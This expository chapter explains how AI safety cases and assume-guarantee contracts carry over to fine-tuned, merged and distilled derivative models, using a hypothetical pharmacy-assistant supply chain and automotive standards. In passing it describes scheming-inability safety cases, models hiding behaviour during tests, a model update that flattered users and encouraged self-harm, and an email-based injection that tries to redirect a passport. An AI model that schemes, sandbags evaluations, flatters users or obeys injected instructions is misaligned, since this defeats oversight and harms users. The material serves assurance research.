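# Assurance Inheritance Across Derivative AI Models and the Downstream Supply Chain

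## Base models, derivatives and what it means to inherit a safety claim

Assurance inheritance means applying a safety argument written for one AI model to the models and products later made from it. A developer may test a model extensively and publish a careful argument that it is safe to use. When other organisations retrain the model, shrink it, merge it with other models or build it into a product, it becomes unclear how much of the argument still applies. An inherited claim is a safety claim that uses evidence about the original model to support a conclusion about the later model or product.

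The upstream developer trains the original, or base, model. A modifier changes someone else's model, and the result is a derivative. An integrator builds a model into a product or service, and a deployer puts that product or service to use. One company often does several of these things. Knowledge about a derivative tends to be split between the modifier and the upstream developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks of its own change, while the upstream developer cannot predict every change that others will make. There are many modifiers. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest model hub, reports more than two million public models there, and theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, puts the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million by August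 2026.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Car makers, healthcare bodies and, more recently, AI developers have also adopted them.

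*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The restriction to a particular object matters a good deal for inheritance, because a fine-tuned copy of a model is, strictly, a different object.

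For example, in its published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (the model's grasp of its own circumstances), and that the model lacks at least one of them. The main evidence that it lacks at least one is its results on test tasks that stand in for real sabotage.

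All of this depends on assumptions about the system and its setting, which the safety case leaves underspecified. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that, in a three-month review, six reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software around it that supplies memory, tools and guardrails. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Their own diagram of a realistic deployment had eleven components, including monitors, a tool gateway and a human reviewer, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Someone inside DeepMind could perhaps fill these gaps from memory, but an outside company that wants to reuse the argument has only the written text.

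A safety case also needs upkeep. Feakins and colleagues describe a document that engineers start at the beginning of development and maintain until they retire the system, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise treats the work as continuous, because threats and capabilities change. An upstream developer that maintains its safety case does so for its own model, so nobody does this work for a derivative unless the modifier takes it on.

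### How people make derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Call the base model's weights W₀.

**Full fine-tuning** continues training on additional data and can change every weight, giving W₁ = W₀ + ΔW. If the modifier publishes the new weights, the upstream developer can subtract W₀ to see how much each weight changed, but not which data caused the change or how it affects the model's behaviour. If the modifier doesn't name the parent model, it can be hard to prove that the published model derives from it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) explains that fine-tuning disrupts both the parameters and the behavioural traits that existing identification methods rely on.

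**Adapters** leave the base weights W₀ unchanged and store the change in a small separate file. The common LoRA method (low-rank adaptation) represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter needs only 131,072, less than one per cent as many. A published adapter is the easiest kind of change to inspect if its maker names the exact base model and revision, as *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) advises. This separation is easy to lose because tools such as the one in Thinking Machines' *build hf model* merge an adapter into its base and save one complete model.

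**Merging** combines the weights of several models without further training. The simplest method averages the models' corresponding weights; the models often share a base (*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, 2025). Another method, task arithmetic, computes each fine-tuned model's difference in weights from the base, ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀, and adds a weighted sum of these differences to W₀ (*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, 2025). A merged model has no training data of its own to examine, and the upstream developer learns of it only if its creator publishes it and lists its parent models.

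**Quantization** rounds a model's weights so that each takes less memory, for instance 4 bits instead of 16. The model learns nothing new, but nearly every weight changes slightly. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages uploaders to post quantized versions separately, link them to the original and document differences in performance. The upstream developer can therefore find the versions whose uploaders follow that advice.

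**Distillation** trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. The student has its own weights, and if its architecture differs from the teacher's, the weight difference ΔW can't be computed. The developer's logs contain the distiller's queries if the teacher ran on the developer's servers, but the developer has no record of them if the distiller ran a downloaded copy.

Upstream developers can learn about public derivatives mostly from the people who upload them. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how an uploader can name a base model in the description file, and its *Hub documentation* lists the relations that the hub recognises: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. Distillation is not on the list. Counts of derivatives are therefore imprecise. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and more than 200,000 when it includes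 every model tagged Qwen.

Derivatives can inherit a base model's defects automatically. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, many for file formats that can run hidden code when a user loads them. They found 419 fine-tuned derivatives by relying on uploaders' own tags, so the true number is probably higher. Some derivatives of one popular text classifier had kept its unsafe file format. Derivatives inherit good behaviour less reliably than a file format because, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes, fine-tuning, merging and distillation can all change safety properties that earlier tests established.

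### Hosted access and published weights

How much control an upstream developer keeps depends largely on how it releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes release options ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download. For inheritance, the important distinction is between a hosted service and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

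A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, keep logs, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and it restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written, and it cannot roll back those copies in the same way.

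A host also has power over the derivatives that customers make on its servers. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Hosted fine-tuning can still be harmful. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used the fine-tuning services of hosted models.

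Once weights are public, the developer keeps none of these controls. It has no usage logs, and users can switch off any filter it ships with the weights. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier for casual misusers, but private copies and re-uploads remain. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

Hosting a model helps the upstream developer keep its own safety argument true, but it can make the integrator's argument harder to maintain. A company that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier that may update the model without notice, and Lee and colleagues observe that this undermines the assumption that the tested configuration will stay fixed. A company that downloads the weights can keep the same file for years and test it as often as it likes.

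### An invented supply chain

The following example is hypothetical. Developer A trains a general model, M, and offers it as a hosted service and as published weights. Company B downloads the weights, fine-tunes M on questions about medicines, sells the result as a pharmacy assistant and posts the tuned weights on a public hub. Hobbyist C merges B's model with a storytelling model and uploads the blend. Company D sends many questions to A's hosted service and distils the answers into a small model that runs on a phone. Hospital E buys B's assistant and connects it to the hospital's patient records without changing any weights.

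| Party | Weights compared with M | What A can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Company B | M's weights, shifted by fine-tuning | A download, and the posted file if A looks for it |
| Hobbyist C | A blend of B's model and another | Possibly nothing, if C's description names only B's model |
| Company D | New weights, trained on M's answers | D's questions and M's answers, in the service logs |
| Hospital E | Identical to those in B's product | Nothing, unless B or E passes it on |

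### Three fates of a claim

When someone changes a model or moves it to a new setting, each claim in the original safety case can carry over unchanged, carry over if stated conditions are met, or need to be demonstrated again. These outcomes can differ between claims about the same derivative.

A claim carries over intact when a change doesn't affect anything its evidence and assumptions depend on. Suppose B has shown that its model file contains no hidden executable code. If E compares checksums and confirms that it has installed an identical file, the claim holds at the hospital too. Claims about a model's history can also carry over, within limits. If A removed certain dangerous texts from M's training data, that remains true of A's training whatever B does later, but it doesn't cover the data B added.

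Other claims depend on conditions that the next party controls. A might show that a filter catches instructions for a deliberate overdose in M's answers, provided the answers are in English and all traffic passes through the filter. B inherits that claim if it installs the filter, sends every answer through it, serves English-speaking users and confirms that the tuned model still writes in a form the filter can read. These are conditions of use, which B must meet for A's argument to hold. B can break a condition without noticing if A never wrote it down. Lee and colleagues recommend that claims specify the context, the boundaries of control and the assumed capabilities from the start, and assurance contracts state such conditions formally.

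The remaining claims need fresh evidence because the change may have altered what the old evidence measured. For example, A used W₀ to test how often M refuses dangerous requests, but B's product runs on W₁. B cannot substitute A's results for its own, but A's results remain true of M and give B a baseline and a list of tests to repeat. Lee and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning, retraining and combining models "invalidate static evidence" is therefore a little too strong.

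It is easier to decide which fate applies when the upstream developer has said where its argument stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends explicit validity boundaries, defined by model version, deployment context and capability thresholds, and a list of events that trigger a new assessment. DeepMind's own boundary, "immediate successors" within four months, was informal, and the reviewers worried that DeepMind would spend those months building the capabilities whose absence the case relied on. The type of boundary greatly affects which derivatives the case covers. A strict version boundary excludes every derivative, even a quantized copy. A capability threshold is less strict, since B could test its model against the threshold and stay covered. A context boundary can exclude E, which changed no weights but gave the assistant access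 to patient records.

An upstream developer can also widen its safety claim before release by testing altered versions of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its gpt-oss models and reported that the resulting models did not reach its high capability thresholds. Such evidence covers a range of possible derivatives, but only if nobody downstream trains harder or with better data than OpenAI did, and OpenAI cannot enforce that.

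The conditions on a safety claim accumulate along a chain. To inherit A's overdose claim, C would have to know and meet A's conditions and any that B added. C's blend has no filter, and its storytelling parent came from someone A has never heard of, so C has to show afresh that the claim holds. C is a hobbyist, who may have neither the tests nor a legal duty to run them. D has thousands of M's answers on file, which are good evidence about M as the teacher model, but D still has to test the student model.

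## Contracts that carry a supplier's claim into an integrator's safety case

Company B needs a safety case for its pharmacy assistant, and much of that case concerns a model that Developer A trained and tested. B could try to write a single argument covering everything from A's training data to the customer at the counter. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an attempt at this for a self-navigating ferry. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at the Norwegian certification company DNV, found that the argument needed too many nodes with too many dependencies between them. The companies sharing responsibility for the ferry also did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. The project then split the argument into parts.

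### Separate arguments for component and system

A modular safety case splits the argument along the boundaries between components, which are often the boundaries between companies. A writes a module about its model M, B writes a module about the assistant, and B's module cites particular claims from A's without repeating the reasoning behind them. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains why the work divides this way. A supplier knows its component best, but it knows too little about the customer's factory to argue that the whole operation is safe. The integrator has to identify the operation's hazards and work out how each component could contribute to them.

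Engineers usually draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language defined in ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes GSN's elements. A goal is a safety claim, a strategy describes how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. A module groups these elements so that engineers can reuse a component's argument when they build the component into another system.

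Modules refer to each other through "away" elements. An away goal in B's module points to a goal that A argues for in another module and, as SCSC's *GSN and SACM* specifies, names that module. A contract module links the two arguments. Suppose B's top goal is that the assistant rarely gives customers harmful advice, and a supporting goal is that M rarely produces such advice in answer to pharmacy questions. A's module has a goal about harmful answers to general medical questions in English. The contract module is the place to argue that A's claim is enough for what B needs, which isn't obvious from the wording.

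### Assume-guarantee contracts

GSN organises the argument but has no rule for deciding whether one party's claim meets another party's need. Computer science has a more exact tool for this, the assume-guarantee contract. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) presents such contracts as a way to subcontract parts of a design in complex supplier chains and still integrate them correctly.

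Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, set out the standard definitions. Start with the set of all possible behaviours. For a deployed language model, one behaviour could be a complete record of the requests it received and the answers it gave. A component M is the set of behaviours that it can show, and a property, such as "no answer contains a lethal dose", is the set of behaviours that meet the criterion. A contract is a pair of properties:

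C = (A, G)

Here A is the set of assumptions about the component's environment, G is the guarantee, and ¬A is every behaviour outside A. These are the usual letters, and A does not refer to Developer A.

**Satisfaction.** M satisfies C if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E that meets the assumptions, or equivalently if M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. The guarantee must hold whenever the assumptions hold, and when they fail, the component may do anything without breaching the contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls the replacement of G by G ∪ ¬A "saturation". Saturation writes the exemption for failed assumptions into the guarantee and doesn't change which components satisfy the contract.

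A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∪ ¬A′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) summarizes refinement as assuming less and guaranteeing more. A guarantee of at most 0.3% harmful answers in English or French refines a guarantee of at most 0.5% in English only. Every component that satisfies C′ also satisfies C, so an integrator whose argument needs only C can accept a component with C′ without changing the rest of the argument.

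**Composition.** Two components that satisfy C₁ and C₂ together satisfy a contract with

G = (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂)

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

The combined contract guarantees everything that the two components guarantee separately. Its assumptions are those of both components, plus two terms for cases in which a component's assumptions hold but it fails to meet its guarantee. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), this is the strongest contract certain to hold when each component meets its own.

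Composition is useful in a supply chain because one party's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption. If B's filter assumes that it receives English text, and A guarantees that M answers English requests in English, then the combined contract only has to assume that customers write in English. Incer and colleagues prove a theorem that permits this kind of simplification, and their software automates it for contracts written as linear inequalities.

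### Two different things called a contract

An assume-guarantee contract is a specification for one component, while a GSN contract is a piece of argument that connects two modules. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) uses both, and renames the GSN contract a "refinement module" to avoid confusion.

In their method, the module for a component contains the argument that the component's guarantee holds if its assumptions do. The refinement module contains the argument that a supplier's guarantee is strong enough to establish an assumption of the component or system that depends on it. For example, B might assume in its module that M gives harmful answers to at most 1% of requests, and the refinement module would show that A's guarantee of 0.5% implies this. If A later replaced M with a model guaranteed only to 0.7%, B would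 have to check the refinement module again, but B's own argument would still hold because it relies only on the 1% limit. B can write its argument without reading A's, which also helps with the confidentiality problem on the ferry project.

The mathematics doesn't establish that any guarantee is true. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave the evidence inside each module to specialists in the field, who have to show that the component behaves as specified and judge whether the contracts are complete.

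### A filter for the pharmacy assistant

Suppose for now that B uses M exactly as A published it. A guarantees that, for these exact weights and a stated range of requests, at most 0.5% of requests receive a harmful answer. B adds a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the filter's vendor says it catches 90% of them. B wants to claim that at most 0.05% of requests result in a customer receiving a harmful answer.

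Let p be the share of requests to which M gives a harmful answer, and c the share of those harmful answers that the filter blocks. The share that reaches customers is

p × (1 − c)

With p at most 0.005 and c at least 0.9, this is at most 0.0005, or 0.05%. In a million requests, M would give at most 5,000 harmful answers, and the filter would let through at most 500 of them.

However, c must be the catch rate on M's own harmful answers. The vendor probably measured 90% on other data, perhaps crude instructions for making poisons. M's training may already have removed most answers like those. The remaining harmful answers could be confident, polite and wrong about the dose, and a filter trained on crude examples might catch 60% of them, or none. At 60%, up to 2,000 harmful answers in a million requests get through. If B has no evidence about the catch rate on M's answers, it can defend only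 the 0.5% bound it had before it bought the filter.

Even that depends on whether B measures harmful answers as a share of requests or of delivered answers. The bound holds for requests if the filter only blocks answers and never rewrites them, but it can fail for delivered answers. If the filter blocked 200,000 harmless answers out of a million and missed all 5,000 harmful ones, 0.625% of the delivered answers would be harmful.

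A filter is especially doubtful if it comes from the same source as the model it checks. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, discuss common-mode failures, in which supposedly separate protections fail in the same way at the same time. They point out that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, and that a safeguard adapted from the same base model may inherit its weaknesses. If B's filter is a tuned copy of M, it may accept a wrong dose for the same reason M suggested it.

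B can settle the question by testing the filter on harmful answers that M actually gives. If the filter catches all of a random sample of 29, B can claim a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, since a filter below that rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. But M gives harmful answers to at most 0.5% of requests, so to collect 29, B would need to send it about 5,800 requests, probably more, and have pharmacists read the answers. If A's bound also has 95% confidence, B can be at least 90% confident that both figures hold.

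Incer and colleagues also define an operation called the quotient, which derives a specification for a missing part from the contract for the whole system and the contract for one part. B could use it to set a filter vendor a better requirement than "catches 90%". The vendor could assume that at most 0.5% of requests produce harmful answers from M, and would have to guarantee that harmful answers get through on no more than 0.05% of requests. If M's true rate is only 0.1%, a filter that catches half of the harmful answers would be enough.

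Suppose B fine-tunes M on questions about medicines. A's evidence was about M, so nobody has shown that the tuned model satisfies the contract. If A wrote the exact weights into its assumptions, that assumption is now false, and by the definition of satisfaction the contract is compatible with any rate of harmful answers. B no longer has a guaranteed bound of 0.5%, or even a looser one such as 0.6% or 1%, so it can't reproduce its earlier result by multiplying an unknown rate by 10%. The filter's catch rate may not hold either, because the tuned model may make different mistakes.

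The tuned model could still be safer than M, and may well be for questions about medicines, but B has to show it. If B repeats A's tests and finds that the tuned model meets the same contract or one that refines it, every argument that relied on the old contract can stay unchanged. Otherwise B has to write a weaker contract and check whether its safety case still holds under it.

### What a contract for a language model would contain

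Hodge and colleagues propose a template for component guarantees: "if {condition} then {component} shall provide {property} with confidence of {confidence}". Their example is a sensor that, above −20°C, measures air pressure to an accuracy of 0.1% with 99% confidence. They also want the supplier to define how the component may fail. A guarantee for a language model needs more terms, as in the following invented contract between A and B.

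| Term | What A and B might agree |
|---|---|
| Model identity | The weights file with a given checksum, plus the version of the software that runs it |
| Permitted changes | None, except an 8-bit version that A has tested and published with its own checksum |
| Request range | Single questions about medicines in English, in stated proportions, with no tools or patient records |
| Required safeguards | A's system prompt, with B's filter on every answer |
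| Guarantee and confidence | Harmful answers to at most 0.5% of requests, by an agreed definition of harm, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if someone publishes an attack that defeats the safeguards |
| Duty to notify | A reports new failures to B within five days, and B reports harmful answers and changes of use to A |

The request range has to include the proportion of each kind of question, because the overall rate of harmful answers depends on the mix. Suppose M gives harmful answers to 0.1% of routine questions but 5% of questions about children's doses. If 8% of A's test questions are about children's doses, the overall rate is 0.49%, and A can truthfully guarantee a rate of at most 0.5%. If 30% of B's customers' questions are about children's doses, B's rate is 1.57%, even though every question falls within the subject range. B could avoid this by asking for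 a separate guarantee for each kind of question.

Permitted changes are the part of the contract that could extend to derivatives. A can list specific altered versions it has tested, such as the 8-bit file. It could also try to guarantee a class of changes, such as every adapter below a certain size, but tests on a few sample adapters wouldn't be enough evidence for that.

A hosted model is harder to identify in a contract because B can't compute a checksum of weights on A's servers. B would need A to commit to keeping the weights and surrounding software the same under a given version name, and to announcing changes before making them. If the weights are open, A may not know whom to notify. Whether these duties can be enforced depends on law and supplier practice, which car makers and their suppliers have worked on for much longer than AI companies have.

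### How well contracts suit language models

A contract can guarantee a single property of a language model and leave everything else open. It doesn't require a full specification, which nobody can write because the model accepts almost any text and "harmful" has no mathematical definition. McGeorge and Glomsrud also allow a guarantee to include its own uncertainty, so a rate of 0.5% is an acceptable guarantee if the evidence supports it. A and B still have to agree on which answers count as harmful, since a pharmacist may well mark answers more strictly than A's graders did.

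A wide range of uses is a more serious problem. In the car industry, a "safety element out of context" is a part that its supplier analyses without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, because the supplier had to analyse every arrangement. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a car might have one, two or more of them. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses. Its supplier can make the analysis manageable by guaranteeing only a narrow range of requests, but the narrower the range, the more integrators are left without a guarantee.

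The failure rates reported for AI models are also far higher than traditional safety engineering allows. McDermid and colleagues compare targets of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours with evaluations in which tens of per cent of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeed. Showing with 95% confidence that a model answers at most one request in a million harmfully would take about three million random requests with no harmful answers. The required rate depends on the use, so B may be able to accept a much higher one if a pharmacist checks each answer before the customer sees it.

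Suppliers and integrators also leave out assumptions because they don't know they are making them. Hodge and colleagues ran into this problem in a laboratory at the University of York. They drove small wheeled robots towards a danger zone and used a commercial radio positioning system to determine when the robots should stop. The supplier claimed an accuracy of 30 cm for 98% of positions, so the researchers added a 30 cm buffer. They followed the supplier's installation instructions and tested nine configurations 50 times each. Only two configurations kept the robots out of the danger zone every time.

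A robot running at low speed stopped safely in all 50 runs, but it failed at the same speed and radio settings when its small onboard computer was also running a data server. The server occasionally took up the processor and delayed the stop command. The researchers could write "the control software has priority on the processor" into the contract only because they had seen this failure. They regard 50 runs as preliminary and calculate that safety guarantees at the precision they want would need 16,369 runs per configuration.

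For M, the hidden condition might be the length of the conversation, or the setting that controls how random its answers are. B's own product might also create the condition. If the filter blocks an answer, the customer may rephrase the question until an answer gets through, and A's tests didn't include this kind of repeated rephrasing.

For this kind of problem, McGeorge and Glomsrud propose that a risk assessment ask whether the guarantee could fail even though all the listed assumptions are true, and whether a supplier's guarantee could hold while the assumption that relies on it is false. If the answer to either question is yes, the parties can improve the component, change the system so that it needs less from the component, or add an assumption to the contract. They expect suppliers and integrators to negotiate over this, and they accept that nobody can be sure of having found every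 assumption without thorough work on the system as built. This approach is reasonable for a company that buys a hosted service and has a contact at the supplier. A company that downloaded open weights may have nobody to negotiate with, and must do more of the testing itself.

Some hazards exist only in the whole system. McGeorge and Glomsrud cite an example from the safety researchers Koopman and Widen, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A robotaxi can protect its passengers and nearby road users and still block a fire engine. Similarly, the connection between M and Hospital E's records system may show one patient's medicines to another, even if M answers questions well and the records system is accurate. Composing the two contracts wouldn't reveal this hazard, because a composed guarantee contains only what follows from the original guarantees.

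They propose writing contracts for the higher levels too, and studying the interactions with a model of the whole system. The robotaxi would then have to guarantee that it keeps out of emergency lanes, because the city's transport system needs it to. This works once somebody has thought of the hazard. For the hospital, this means E still has to analyse its own system from the top, and A's contract saves it only part of the work on M.

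### Contracts on what an agent does

Some of these difficulties disappear if the contract covers an AI agent's actions and makes no claim about the model behind them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes this approach for agents that use tools, for instance to send documents or make payments. The agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call meets the agreed constraints. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

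In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock rejects the call because no valid proof exists, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

A proof shows that the constraints hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a hostile one, under assumptions about the checker, the tools and the agent's isolation. None of these assumptions depends on how the agent reasons. This is very useful for inheritance because the guarantee would remain if someone fine-tuned or replaced the underlying model, as long as the new agent had no way around the Airlock.

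The guarantee is about recorded states, so it protects people in the real world only if two further conditions hold, called fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the records continue to describe the world accurately. It would fail if a budget record showed €1,900 but a hotel had charged an extra fee that wasn't recorded. Adequacy means that keeping to the written constraints is enough to give the parties the protection they wanted.

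Company B could use such a system to stop its assistant from ordering more than a permitted quantity of a drug. It would help much less with bad advice, because no formula can identify a harmful answer. The system lets the parties appoint an "expert", such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. B would then have to show that the expert judges medical advice reliably, which is much the same problem as with the filter.

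### The model's argument inside the system's

Recent frameworks for AI safety cases use modules to place the argument about a model within a larger one. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". Its top-level argument is ethical and covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control. One or more arguments about complete AI systems support it, and arguments about individual models support those.

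The York team distinguishes models built for a specific purpose from general-purpose ones, and allows a link between the safety arguments for the two kinds. In the pharmacy example, the hospital would write the system argument, Company B would write a purpose-specific argument for its tuned model, and Developer A's safety case for M would support B's argument. An assurance contract could supply the content of the link between A's safety case and B's argument.

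Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for general-purpose models mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and rarely specify a context of use. A system's safety argument, by contrast, starts from the hazards of a particular setting. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians in the same cases. The engineers changed what the system learned from and penalised sudden dose changes during training, which brought the figure down to 8%. The hospital could not have learned about this risk from a developer's tests for weapons knowledge.

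The paper accepts that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever the model is used, so it doesn't conclude that capability tests are unnecessary. A's evidence on these abilities would be useful to every integrator that runs M unmodified, and few integrators could produce it themselves.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers give system engineers a usable description of the general ways a model goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes", such as poor performance when conditions differ from those in training. The integrator would then ask what each class could lead to in its own setting. Their example is a self-driving car taken from France to Germany, where the road signs may have different sizes or meanings. Chemical engineers have long searched for hazards in this way, using prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". With these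 prompts, the integrator of the pharmacy assistant might find a missing warning about alcohol, a dose above the maximum, or advice about a different drug with a similar name. McDermid and colleagues describe the idea as speculative, and refining the classes until integrators can apply them is still a research problem.

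## How car, railway and smart-card makers reuse a supplier's evidence

Several older industries have formal rules for reusing a supplier's safety or security evidence. The rules cover matters that an assurance contract leaves to the two companies, such as who confirms the supplier's assumptions, who may read its confidential test results and when those results become too old to use. They suit components that stay the same after testing, but many AI models change.

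### Car parts developed for an unknown vehicle

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles whose malfunction could injure someone. Engineers normally start with the vehicle. They identify its hazards, give each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, and work out what each component must do to keep the risk acceptable. A company that sells one operating system to many carmakers can't start there because it doesn't know the vehicle.

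Such a supplier can develop a Safety Element out of Context (SEooC). It writes down the requirements and surroundings it expects in a future vehicle, then develops and tests the part against them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) gives operating systems, communication software and software libraries as examples. The integrator receives the part, the evidence and a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines the manual as the constraints and activities that apply when someone integrates or uses the part. The integrator then has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. The ISO standard doesn't require an outside authority to approve this step.

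In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues studied the use of one such part in two wheel loaders, construction machines that lift material with a large arm. The part was software that moves the arm to a stored position when the driver presses a button. One assumed requirement was that the arm stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of that position. The software could add an error of 0.01 radians, so the guarantee assumed an angle sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, a mechanism accurate to 0.01 and a stored position with no error.

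The larger loader, which works on closed construction sites, didn't meet these assumptions. Its engineers reused the software anyway, because the machine's tasks need little precision and a misplaced arm there would affect quality but not safety. The smaller loader often works in public places, where accuracy matters much more. Its engineers fitted a better sensor and added a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position, and the 0.04 guarantee then held. They didn't meet another assumption, that the sensor and the stored position never supply a wrong value, because doing so would have cost too much.

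An unmet assumption therefore doesn't rule out reuse, but someone has to notice it and work out what it means for the particular machine. Šljivo and colleagues criticise the standard because it instructs integrators to validate the assumptions but gives no detailed guidance on how to do so. They were writing about the first edition, but the 2018 edition still states the duty in a single note that refers to another part of the standard.

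### Dividing the work between carmaker and supplier

When a carmaker orders a part to its own requirements, it and the supplier know each other and can divide the safety work in advance through a Development Interface Agreement (DIA). According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, a DIA names a safety manager on each side and sets out each company's activities, the people or departments responsible, the documents they will exchange and the safety targets, such as Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). Cloud providers and their customers divide security controls in a broadly similar way.

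Under ISO 26262, the carmaker and its suppliers comply jointly. The carmaker must evaluate a supplier's capability before choosing it, and the same rules apply between suppliers and subcontractors all the way down the chain. The result is a set of agreed documents, such as analyses and test reports, that the carmaker can use in its own safety case. The companies arrange the safety assessments themselves.

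However, the standard doesn't prescribe who does what. Slides from the Italian industry group Automotive SPIN (2021) note that a carmaker could even hand the hazard analysis to a supplier. The slides describe this freedom as unavoidable, since safety emerges from the whole system and no fixed division of work would suit every project. But it also means a complete, signed agreement can give a task to a company that lacks the knowledge to do it. For example, Company B could ask Developer A to analyse the hazards of the pharmacy assistant even though A has never met B's customers.

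The rules on distributed development also don't cover purchases that place no safety responsibility on the supplier, such as standard components. A company that downloads open weights under a licence disclaiming all liability is probably in this position. ISO 26262 offers two routes for off-the-shelf software, which can be developed as an SEooC or go through a separate qualification procedure. If A has done neither, B has to do the work.

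### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is ISO's specification for AI in vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full standard, and ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026. It extends ISO 26262 and also ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development process for AI, requirements for training data and for the safety argument, and periodic re-evaluation of that argument once vehicles are on the road. It also has a clause on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model.

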